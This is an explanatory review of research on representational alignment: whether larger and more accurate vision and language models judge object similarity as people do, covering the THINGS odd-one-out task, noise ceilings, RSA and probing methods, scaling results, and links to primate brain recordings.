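# Do Larger and More Capable AI Models Form More Human-Like Concepts?

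## What does it mean for a model's concepts to be close to human ones?

Today's image and language models are artificial neural networks. A network of this kind converts its input, such as a photograph of a cat or the word "cat", into a long list of numbers (a vector) and does the rest of its work on that list. The list is the network's representation of the cat. Inputs that a network handles in similar ways usually have similar lists, so the list for a cat might be close to the one for a dog and far from the one for a candelabra. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model and people treat the same pairs of things as similar or different.

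Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have all studied this match, often without reading each other's work. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys the three literatures and finds the same ideas in each under different names. Researchers in all three fields ask whether the match improves as models become larger and more capable. If capable learners move towards human concepts on their own, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, people will find models easier to interpret and instruct. If they do not, developers have to train the match in, or at least check for it.

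### Why psychologists ask about similarity

Researchers can't observe a person's concepts directly, and asking people to describe them doesn't work very well. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a tomato. People may recognise a tomato by its colour or shape, and also know that it is a fruit, that it goes into salads, and that an unhappy audience can throw it. Few would mention the throwing if asked to list what they know about tomatoes. An earlier study asked hundreds of people to list properties of 541 objects and collected 2,526 properties. But such lists show only whether a property was named, not how strongly it applies, and people leave out many properties that most objects share.

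Judging similarity is less demanding because people only have to decide which things seem alike. The researcher then infers which properties influenced their judgments. Psychologists have worked this way since the 1950s. In multidimensional scaling, a technique from the early 1960s, a computer places items in a space so that the pairs people judged similar lie close together.

Comparing similarities also avoids the need to match a model's vector to a person's mind entry by entry, which is impossible because no single number in the vector corresponds to any particular thing in the mind. Pairwise similarities exist for both the model and the person, so those can be compared. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes this idea geometrically for the brain. Each neuron is one dimension of a space, each object is a point in it, and the distances between the points show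 which distinctions a brain region makes and which it disregards. The same description fits a model, with the model's units in place of neurons.

Brain recordings may not be better evidence about human concepts than people's similarity judgments. According to Peterson (2018), these judgments contain detail that is missing from activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. Activity there resembles activity in the same region of a monkey's brain more than it resembles those judgments.

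### The THINGS odd-one-out task

Much of the evidence comes from one database, THINGS, which contains 1,854 everyday object concepts and about 26,000 photographs of them. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three unlabeled photographs, each of a different concept, and picks the one least like the other two, which is the same as picking the most similar pair. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that, unlike rating scales, this task does not require participants to agree on what "7 out of 10 similar" means.

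The third picture sets the context in which people compare the other two. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a tomato. Next to milk and a table, the tomato goes with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk and wine may pair up as drinks. Next to lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because one can throw both. Over many triplets, each object appears in many such contexts, so people compare it on different properties.

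The first large dataset held 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) enlarged it to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. But 1,854 concepts form about 1.06 billion different triplets, of which the first dataset covered roughly 0.14% and the second 0.44%. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the earlier data, points out that using so small a sample requires assuming that people's choices depend on far fewer dimensions than there are objects.

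Zheng and colleagues built their method on that assumption. They gave each object a vector x whose entries are never negative and mostly zero, and took the similarity of two objects to be the dot product of their vectors (multiply the matching entries and add up). The probability that people pair objects i and j, when the third object is k, is then

P(i and j pair up) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

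A computer adjusts the vectors to make the choices people made as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes unneeded entries to zero. The result is an embedding, which gives every object a position in a common space. The first dataset gave 49 dimensions and the larger one gave 66. People can name most of these dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "colourful". Some of the new dimensions are finer versions of old ones, such as desserts instead of food in general.

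The assumption seems to hold. In one test, Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects, removed every triplet that contained two of them, and refitted the embedding. The refitted embedding predicted how similar people would find those objects to each other, with a correlation of 0.90.

Some studies compare a model with people's raw choices, and others with the embedding fitted to those choices. Both kinds of data average over many people and contexts, which is an idealisation. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance because people's judgments depend on context and on the direction of the comparison. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model with fixed vectors pairs the two vehicles and treats the dog as the odd one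 out, but people who compared the pictures with one of a deer chose the canoe as the odd one out.

The type of task also affects what a similarity measure captures. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks with 100 participants each. Reaction-time tasks mostly reflected how things look, sorting tasks mostly reflected what things mean, and choice tasks such as the odd-one-out reflected both. THINGS uses the odd-one-out task, so "human-like concepts" measured this way include a good deal of shape and colour.

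### A worked triplet

A model can take the same test. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors x and y is their cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per object, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model has these vectors:

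- cat = (4, 3, 0)
- dog = (3, 4, 0)
- candelabra = (0, 3, 4)

Each has length 5, because 16 + 9 = 25. The three similarities are

- cat and dog: (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96
- dog and candelabra: (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48
- cat and candelabra: (0 + 9 + 0) / 25 = 0.36

Cat and dog are the closest pair, so the model picks the candelabra as the odd one out. Nearly everyone would agree, and the model's pick counts as correct. Its odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets where it picks the same item as the human participant.

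This measurement is zero-shot, meaning the researcher uses the vectors as they are and fits nothing to human data. The researcher must still choose which layer to use, because a network processes an input in layers and each layer has its own vector. Muttenthaler and colleagues used layers at or near the output of their image models, where agreement with people was higher than in earlier layers.

### Chance and the noise ceiling

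A model that guesses will match people on 33.3% of triplets on average. The highest possible score is below 100% because people disagree with each other.

To find out how much, the THINGS team put 1,000 triplets to about 25 people each. A model gives the same answer every time it meets a triplet, so the best it can possibly do is to give the most popular human answer. Its expected score on that triplet is the share of people who gave that answer, and the noise ceiling is the average of these shares over all triplets:

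ceiling = average over triplets of (votes for the most popular answer / all votes).

The share of people who give the most common answer will be close to 100% for cat, dog and candelabra. Knife, table and candelabra is much harder, because a knife and a table both belong to a meal, a candelabra stands on a table, and a knife and a candelabra are both small metal objects. If people split 45%, 30% and 25% on it, no model can be right more than 45% of the time on average. A test made up of these two triplets, with 98% agreement on the easy one, would have a ceiling of 71.5%. The ceiling for the THINGS triplets was 67.22%, plus or minus about one percentage point.

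A raw score should therefore be read relative to chance and the ceiling. A model that scores 55% has covered about 64% of the distance between them, so it is doing better than its raw score may suggest. For comparison, the embedding that Zheng and colleagues fitted directly to the human choices reached 63.7%, and they estimated the ceiling at 67.3%.

The estimated ceiling is slightly too high. Even if a triplet were a three-way tie, one answer would get at least 9 of 25 votes, or 36% instead of 33.3%. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their two later samples gave ceilings of 68.74% and 67.67%. They also showed some people the same triplet twice, and these people repeated their choice 86.34% of the time. That figure is probably inflated, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Even so, it suggests that much of the gap between the ceiling and 100% comes from stable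 differences between people rather than carelessness. These comparisons therefore measure how close a model's concepts are to those of an average person.

### Other ways to score the match

Odd-one-out accuracy only registers which pair is closest. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all the pairs. The researcher makes a table of the similarity between every two items according to the model, makes a second table from human judgments or brain activity, and correlates the two. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation,

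ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [m(m² − 1)],

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank in one table and its rank in the other (the formula assumes no ties). In the worked triplet the model's order is cat–dog, dog–candelabra, cat–candelabra. Suppose people put cat–candelabra second and dog–candelabra third. The model still gets the odd one out right, but two pairs have swapped places, Σd² is 2, and ρ is only 0.5. With ranks, RSA leaves out how large the differences are. It also takes the model's numbers as they come, and has no way to discount those that have nothing to do with what people care about.

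A linear probe does discount them. The researcher looks for a matrix W, a table of weights that stretches, shrinks and mixes the entries of the model's vectors, such that the new vectors Wx predict human choices as well as possible. Muttenthaler and colleagues set the similarity of two images to Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ), converted similarities into choice probabilities with the same formula that Zheng and colleagues used, and chose the W that minimises

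−(1/n) Σ log P(the pair that people chose) + λ‖W‖².

Here n is the number of triplets, and the last term keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting. They then tested W on objects not used in the fitting. If W multiplied every vector by the same factor, it would change how confident the predictions were but not the predictions themselves. Reducing only the entries for background colour, for example, could change many predictions. A probe does not measure how prominent the human-relevant information was in the original vector. A high score shows that the information is somewhere in the vector, but the model may make little use of it.

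An example in the survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues shows how much these two approaches can disagree. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Linear regression, which can reweight neurons as a probe does, finds the two systems identical because each contains both signals. RSA finds them very different. Neither result is wrong, because regression tests whether the systems contain the same information, while RSA is also sensitive to how much of each system is devoted to each signal.

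Procrustes R² compares positions instead of similarities. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used it on 77 language models. They did not look at the models' internal vectors at all. They took 128 of the THINGS concepts and put about 35,000 questions to each model, asking which of two items is more similar to a third. From the answers they built a map of the 128 concepts in 30 dimensions, much as one would for a human participant. A computer then rotates, rescales and shifts the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one, and the score is

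R² = 1 − (squared distances left over after the fit) / (total squared spread of the human positions).

A score of 1 means the maps coincide, and 0 means the model's map accounts for none of the human layout. The measure ignores the orientation, size and location of the model's map, which is harmless because none of them affects which concepts are relatively close. It also combines all the mismatches into one total, so two models can get the same score while misplacing different concepts.

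Error consistency comes from a different kind of experiment, in which people and models name what is in a picture and sometimes get it wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether the two go wrong on the same pictures. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures just by both being right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

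κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and c_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If a person gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong and a model gets 20 wrong, including 8 of the same ones, they agree on 86. They would be expected to agree on 74 by chance, so κ is 0.12 / 0.26, or 0.46. A κ of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

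κ leaves out what the wrong answer was. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a boat, that counts as agreement. Nor is it fully independent of accuracy, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain. In the example, even a model that erred on all 10 of the person's pictures would reach only 0.62, because it makes 10 further errors of its own. When the two accuracies are equal κ has a simple reading: it is the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the overlap.

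### Matching choices and matching mechanisms

None of these scores shows that a model reaches its answers the way people do. The survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues illustrates this with quicksort and bubblesort, two methods that sort a list through quite different steps but return the same result. A language model might reject the candelabra because its vectors for cat and dog lie close together, or it might work out the answer from what it has read about pets and furniture.

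Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. A clear mismatch in errors therefore counts against a shared strategy, while a match only leaves the possibility open.

Measuring a model's internal vectors gets closer to its mechanism than measuring its answers, and the two measurements can give different results within a single study. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared language models with people on word similarity and found that agreement with human choices depended on a model's size, but the agreement of its internal representations did not. Someone who saw only the choices would have concluded that size makes concepts more human-like. Even a perfect match between vectors would only concern what a system has encoded, and the system could still differ from people in how it produced and used that encoding.

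### What "bigger" and "better" can mean

"Larger and more capable" is also ambiguous, because people call a model "bigger" or "better" for at least four different reasons.

Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in a network. The language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested have from 100 million to 42 billion parameters. The amount of training data can vary independently of parameter count, so researchers can train a small network on an enormous dataset. They count training data in images for vision models and in tokens (words or pieces of words) for language models.

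Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For standard language models, it is roughly six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens, so a tenfold rise in compute might mean a larger network, more text, or both. "Scale" can refer to compute, parameter count, or the number of training tokens, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

Capability is performance on tasks, which researchers measure with benchmarks. The standard benchmark for image models has long been ImageNet, which involves sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. A common one for language models is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scale usually raises capability, but so do cleaner data and better training methods, and small recent language models outscore much larger ones from a few years earlier.

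Capability in this sense doesn't require a model to see similarity the way humans do. To do well on ImageNet, a model has to tell cats, dogs and candle holders apart, but it doesn't have to place cats closer to dogs than to candle holders.

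## Do larger and more accurate image models judge similarity more as people do?

Before 2022, researchers mostly approached this question indirectly, by checking whether image models make the same mistakes as people or how well the models predict activity in primate brains. The results were mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead compared the models with human similarity judgments, in a study that appeared in its final form in 2023. Later work on the question builds on that study.

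They tested nearly 80 networks that other teams had already trained. Most had learned to classify ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs. A few had learned from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, or from EcoSet, which was designed to give models more human-like vision. Seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned from ImageNet pictures without the labels. The largest models came from Google and OpenAI. One was a vision transformer, ViT-G/14, trained on Google's private set of about three billion labelled images. The others, CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC, are image/text models, which learn to represent an image and its own caption similarly and mismatched pairs differently.

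The human data came from three datasets, mainly the first THINGS dataset. For the other two, people arranged photographs on a computer screen, placing them closer together the more similar they seemed. Twenty people arranged 118 photographs for one, and twenty arranged 144 photographs of 48 kinds of object for the other.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used odd-one-out accuracy for THINGS and RSA for the arranged pictures, measuring each zero-shot and again after a linear probe. They fitted the probe only to THINGS choices, so the arranged pictures also tested whether what it learned would generalize, and it did. A follow-up by Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, reports that for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model, the probe raised the correlation with people from 0.36 to 0.73 on the first set of arranged pictures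 and from 0.36 to 0.64 on the second.

### Accuracy and size

ImageNet accuracy predicted human alignment poorly. Across all the models, its correlation with odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099 zero-shot and 0.222 after probing, so differences in ImageNet accuracy account for about 1% and 5% of the variation, respectively.

The odd-one-out format does not explain why more accurate classifiers are hardly better at matching people's choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues made 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, by taking two pictures from one broad category and one from another, so that the labels rather than human judgments determined the right answer. Accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, which means that better classifiers tended to be better at finding the odd one out when the answer depended on category.

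Having more parameters didn't help either. Three networks from the ResNet family, with 50, 101 and 152 layers and trained the same way, scored 56.05%, 55.95% and 56.04% after probing, although the largest has more than twice as many parameters as the smallest.

Among image/text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did worse zero-shot on the THINGS triplets. The smallest CLIP model scored 73.3% on ImageNet and 52.8% on the triplets, while CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 83.9% and only 46.7%. After probing, their triplet scores were 59.9% and 60.6%, and the correlation between ImageNet and triplet accuracy across all the image/text models became slightly positive. So the more accurate models still had the information that people use, but it was less prominent in their vectors until the probe brought it out.

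Both sets of arranged pictures gave the same results. ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to alignment among the ImageNet models, but among the image/text models, the more accurate ones tended to be less aligned before probing.

### Training objective and data

Much larger differences appeared between networks with the same architecture but different training objectives (the quantities that training tries to improve). Two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet show this. One used label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming completely confident in any category. It scored 77.6% on ImageNet and 45.8% zero-shot on THINGS. The other used cosine softmax, which considers only the direction of a vector and not its length. It scored 77.9% on ImageNet but 52.8% zero-shot on THINGS.

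Changing the architecture while keeping the objective raised accuracy on ImageNet much more than it raised agreement with human similarity judgments on THINGS. NASNet-L beats the older Inception-V1 by seven percentage points on ImageNet (80.8% against 73.6%), but by only about one point on THINGS (51.7% against 50.4%).

The self-supervised models all had the ResNet-50 architecture too. Two of them, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, use a contrastive objective: they pull together two altered copies of the same picture and push different pictures apart. Barlow Twins and SwAV match up altered copies without directly pushing other pictures away. They are the better classifiers, but they match people less well:

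| Model | Contrastive? | ImageNet accuracy | THINGS, zero-shot | THINGS, probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | yes | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| SimCLR | yes | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Barlow Twins | no | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| SwAV | no | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |

Two older models, trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or to tell how far a picture had been rotated, scored below 40% zero-shot. They also had low accuracy on ImageNet, so low accuracy and low alignment can still occur together.

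More training data also helped, but not with every network. A medium-sized vision transformer scored 56.5% after probing when trained on ImageNet-21K, compared with 50.5% when trained on ordinary ImageNet. A larger transformer scored about the same with either dataset (51.3% and 51.4%).

In three networks, training on EcoSet, a set of pictures chosen with human vision in mind, did not produce more human-like similarity judgments than training on ImageNet. After probing, AlexNet, an early image network, scored 51.3% when trained on EcoSet and 53.8% when trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 50.6% with EcoSet and between 53.7% and 56.1% with standard training on ImageNet. A third network, compared before probing, did about equally well with either dataset. Later experiments have tested the choice of training data and objectives more systematically.

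### Some concepts fit better than others

An average over all triplets hides large differences between concepts. To find them, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a 45-dimensional embedding they had fitted to the human choices much as Zheng and colleagues had fitted theirs. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect model could score 100%. Then they sorted these triplets by the dimension that best explained why people had paired two of the objects.

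Models captured food and animals well, but sports and royal objects badly. Models trained only on ImageNet did worst on sports and royal objects. After probing, the image/text models and ViT-G/14 did best on almost every dimension. The zero-shot ranking varied more across dimensions. Image/text models were among the worst on vehicles, and the best ImageNet model beat ViT-G/14 on tools, paper and liquids.

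In general, the more a dimension mattered to people's choices, the better the models' vectors predicted it. For most models, a linear regression explained more than 70% of the variance in the leading dimensions and less in the minor ones. Fixing a model's weakest concepts might therefore raise its overall score only a little.

### How far the best models are from the ceiling

After probing, all the image/text models and ViT-G/14 scored between about 60% and 61.5%. VICE reaches about 64% and the noise ceiling is 67.2%. As a share of the distance from chance to the ceiling, a score of 61.5% comes to

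(61.5 − 33.3) / (67.2 − 33.3) = 0.83.

| | Odd-one-out accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 46.7% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probed | 56.0% | 0.67 |
| Image/text models and ViT-G/14, probed | 60–61.5% | 0.79–0.83 |
| VICE, fitted to human choices | 64% | 0.90 |
| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 1 |

The models in the third row learned from as few as 400 million images, for CLIP, and as many as 6.6 billion, for BASIC. The best CLIP model scored 61.1% and BASIC scored 61.2%. Muttenthaler and colleagues argued that because 16 times as many images made so little difference, even larger datasets are unlikely to close the gap, and models may need some other kind of supervision.

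The gap is in one respect smaller than it looks, because VICE was trained on human choices about the same objects it was tested on, while each probe had to predict choices about objects that were not in its training data. The probes were also trained on only about 433,000 triplets, because the researchers had to discard every triplet that mixed training objects with test objects. A model that matched people as well as VICE does might still score below 64% under those conditions.

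On triplets where people almost all agree, the models trained on ImageNet chose the wrong item 10% to 30% of the time, while the image/text models and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors, even zero-shot. Their remaining errors are mostly on triplets where people disagree with each other, and the task is to guess which of several reasonable answers a person will prefer. By this test, the models trained on the most data are much more human-like than the others.

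### Is scaling alone unlikely to be enough?

The study's evidence for this conclusion is strongest on parameter count at a fixed amount of data, because in several families of ImageNet models, the larger models matched people no better than the smaller ones. The evidence that alignment levels off as data grows is weaker. Only 11 of the models were trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, and eight of those were versions of CLIP that shared one dataset. That evidence therefore comes from only four datasets, which also differ in content and in the models trained on them.

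The probe may partly explain the levelling off. According to *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), fitting different models to THINGS choices makes their similarity patterns more alike, which would tend to even out their scores.

Ready-made models also differ in many ways at once. The study included two networks from different sources with the same 152-layer ResNet architecture. After probing, the one with 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet scored 56.0% on THINGS, while the one with 82.3% on ImageNet scored 50.7% on THINGS. If a different training method can move alignment by five points, a small effect of size could easily go unnoticed in a mixed collection.

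Alignment does seem to rise with size among the CLIP models built on ResNets, which all learned from the same 400 million image/text pairs. Four of them form a series in which each needs about four times as much compute as the one before. Their probed scores were 59.9%, 60.4%, 60.9% and 61.1%, a gain of only about 0.4 points per step. At that rate, reaching the ceiling would take 16 more steps, and the last model would need about four billion times the compute of the largest one tested. CLIP's three vision transformers showed no clear trend.

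The follow-up by Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues isolates the effect of training data fairly well. They tested two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, one trained on CLIP's original 400 million image-text pairs and the other on about two billion pairs from LAION, a public collection. With five times as much data, the zero-shot score rose from 46.7% to 47.5% and the probed score from 60.1% to 60.5%. On the 144 arranged pictures, the model with more data did slightly worse, with or without the probe.

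Together, these comparisons make the original conclusion plausible for networks of this kind. More parameters or more image/text pairs help a little at best. Moving from ImageNet to a much larger and more varied dataset helps a lot, but the study can't separate the effect of the number of images from that of their variety. Separating the two requires training networks from scratch and varying one factor at a time, as later experiments did.

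### Newer models

The best probed score has risen only slightly since the original study, from 0.83 to 0.85 of the distance from chance to the ceiling. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a transformation to SigLIP-So400m, a newer image/text model from Google, and reached 61.7% on THINGS, where they put the ceiling at 66.67%. They fitted the transformation to estimates of how people's choices would divide as well as to single choices, which may have helped.

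They then collected a new set of triplets, called Levels, from 473 people, and tested models on it without fitting them to human data. Some triplets contained two pictures of the same kind of thing and one of another kind. SigLIP matched the majority of people on 82% of these. A large image classifier did so on 94%, more often than one person typically agrees with the rest (89%). Other triplets contained three broadly different things. On these, scores ranged from 36%, barely above chance, to 57% for DINOv2, a self-supervised model from Meta. People agreed with each other 62% of the time. Google's general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which take both text and images, did about as well as the better image models or slightly better. EcoSet models again did badly.

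This pattern fits an explanation that Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues had suggested. A contrastive objective penalises a model for placing unrelated pictures close together. Once a group of pictures is far enough from all the others, its exact position hardly affects the penalty. A model can therefore learn very well which pictures show cats without learning whether cats belong nearer to fish or to furniture, and more training of the same kind won't necessarily teach it that.

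Size still seems to matter little within a newer family of models. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026), the small and base versions of DINOv2 both had a zero-shot correlation of 0.52 with human distances between THINGS objects, although the base version has about four times as many parameters. On two other datasets, the base version scored higher on one (0.55 against 0.50) and lower on the other (0.68 against 0.79). SigLIP did better than both on THINGS, with 0.64, but worse than DINOv2 when Born and colleagues showed people triplets alongside other pictures that set a context. In that task, unmodified DINOv2 predicted 53.6% of the choices and SigLIP 47.1%.

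*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for the same conclusion. The study broke down the representations of 162 image models into dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted people's THINGS choices better (r = 0.76). But how widely shared a model's dimensions were had almost no relation to its parameter count (r = 0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (ρ = −0.04). Size might still improve alignment in some other way, but larger and more accurate models did not tend to have more of these widely shared dimensions.

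Some general-purpose models match human similarity judgments more often than dedicated image models do. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 500 THINGS triplets and counted how often each model picked the most popular human answer. Because of this scoring method, their results can't be compared with the 67.2% ceiling. The best dedicated image model was a CLIP model with 49.8%, ahead of SigLIP (45.6%), its successor SigLIP 2 (43.4%) and DINOv2 (43.2%). Ten of the 23 commercial models scored higher than that CLIP model, and GPT-5.5 scored highest with 56.2%.

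Newer or larger commercial models were not reliably better, though. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, came second with 54.6%, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%, about what a model would get by always choosing the first picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 41.3%, well below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 50.9%. With 500 triplets, each score has a margin of error of about four points, which is too small to explain these drops. These models answered in words, so a low score could come from how a model handles the question rather than how it represents the pictures.

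Some of the disagreement might arise because THINGS participants aren't told what to compare, but models and people also disagree when the aspect is specified. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgments from people who were told which aspect of the pictures to compare, such as colour, pose or lighting. Even the strongest general-purpose models they tested often disagreed with these judgments. Training a model further on the judgments narrowed the gap considerably.

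## Can higher accuracy make a vision model less human-like?

On the THINGS triplets, a network's ImageNet accuracy barely affected how human-like it was. In some other comparisons, similarity to people or monkeys rises with accuracy up to a certain level and then falls, so the best classifiers are less similar than much weaker ones. But on other tests, very accurate networks are the most human-like so far.

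### Judging distorted pictures

The clearest reversal comes from Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* They used BAPPS, a collection of image patches 64 pixels wide. A person sees an original patch and two distorted copies, such as one blurred and one noisy, and picks the copy that looks closer to the original. The patches are so small that people attend to local detail rather than to what the picture shows.

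To get a network's answer, the researchers compare its internal activity for the original x with its activity for a copy x₀:

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers [ (1/n) Σ over positions ‖y − y₀‖² ].

Here y and y₀ are a layer's vectors for the two patches at the same position, scaled to the same length, and n is the number of positions in that layer. The copy with the smaller distance is the network's choice, and the score for that choice is the share of people who agree with it. If four out of five people choose the blurred copy, a network that chooses it gets 0.8 and one that chooses the noisy copy gets 0.2. The average over all patches, times 100, is the perceptual score. Guessing would give 50. People score only 73.9 because they often disagree with each other, and a network that always matched the majority would score about 80. Even an untrained network gets 64.3, so the differences between trained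 networks are small.

Kumar and colleagues trained networks of several families on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 pixels. EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and had a perceptual score of 67.2. ResNet-18 classified only 52.0% correctly but scored 68.5, and ResNet-6, which has only six layers, scored 69.1. Networks even shallower than ResNet-6 did worse on both measures. Beyond the accuracy at which perceptual scores peaked, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84. ResNet-200 had about the same perceptual score as ResNet-3, although its accuracy was 45 percentage points higher.

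The researchers also varied depth, width, training time and other settings one at a time, for a total of 722 networks. Training time gives the cleanest comparison because the network is otherwise the same. ResNet-200 had a perceptual score of 67.6 when fully trained, but 69.5 when the researchers stopped its training early. Whenever the training schedule changed the learning rate, the ResNets' accuracy jumped and their perceptual scores dropped. These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation across ready-made networks.

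The cause is still unclear. A network's sensitivity to distortions did not correlate with its perceptual score, which is evidence against the idea that better classifiers score lower because they ignore distortions such as blur. The reversal also persisted when Kumar and colleagues used other distance formulas, looked at layers separately or trained on fewer categories. Fitting a linear layer to human judgments reduced ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8. So, as with the linear probes on THINGS, some of the information people use was still in the more accurate network's vectors but was less prominent.

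A lead of 1.5 points is meaningful here, because ResNet-6 covers half of the distance from an untrained network to the human score, while ResNet-200 covers about a third. But the test is about blur, noise and compression, so a network could do badly on it and still place cats closer to dogs than to candelabras.

### Predicting neurons in the monkey brain

In the 2010s, neuroscientists found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also better predicted how neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex respond to pictures. Many hoped that progress in computer vision would keep producing better models of the brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks to see whether the more accurate ones still predicted neural responses better.

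The researchers used recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs many times while looking at different points in them, so the recordings mapped which parts of each photograph made the neurons fire. The researchers fitted a regression to predict each neuron's responses from the activity of a network layer. They tested it on a photograph left out of the fitting, correlated the predicted responses with the real ones, and divided the correlation by the neuron's noise ceiling. Each network's score came from its best layer.

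Networks with moderate ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons' responses best. A large ResNet with 84.9% accuracy did no better than a small ConvNeXt with 74.3%. The neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually appear near faces, whereas the best-fitting units in the large ResNet responded strongly to backgrounds. Self-supervised training did not improve the predictions, and neither did adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to mislead the network.

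In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of networks. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the visual system, predictions of inferotemporal activity improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Scores declined as accuracy rose further. The researchers also tested hundreds of networks from an open library, of which 111 matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet with several correct labels per picture, and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a far less accurate network from 2019.

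These trend lines follow the best predictor at each level of accuracy, so they show a falling upper limit, not a decline in every network. The 2023 recordings also cover only 28 photographs and come from areas chosen for their response to faces. In controlled experiments that vary model size and training data, neural alignment levels off. It is therefore safer to say that alignment has stopped improving as networks become more accurate than to say that it is getting worse.

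### Which parts of a picture matter

A network could name objects correctly while relying on parts of the picture that people ignore. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) studied which parts people rely on, using an online game called ClickMe. A player sees an ImageNet photograph labelled with its category and paints over the parts most useful for recognising the object, while a neural network tries to recognise it from the painted parts alone. The player gets more points the sooner the network succeeds, and each round lasts at most seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, or about 2.4 per photograph. Averaging a photograph's maps gives each pixel an importance score, equal to the share of players who painted it.

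Players mostly painted the faces of animals and the distinctive parts of objects, such as wheels and cockpits. These parts are enough for recognition. In a separate experiment, people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They reached their best performance once they could see 40% of the important region, which is 6% of the picture. Another group saw the regions that attract attention when people look at a picture without a task, and reached their best performance only when the whole picture was visible.

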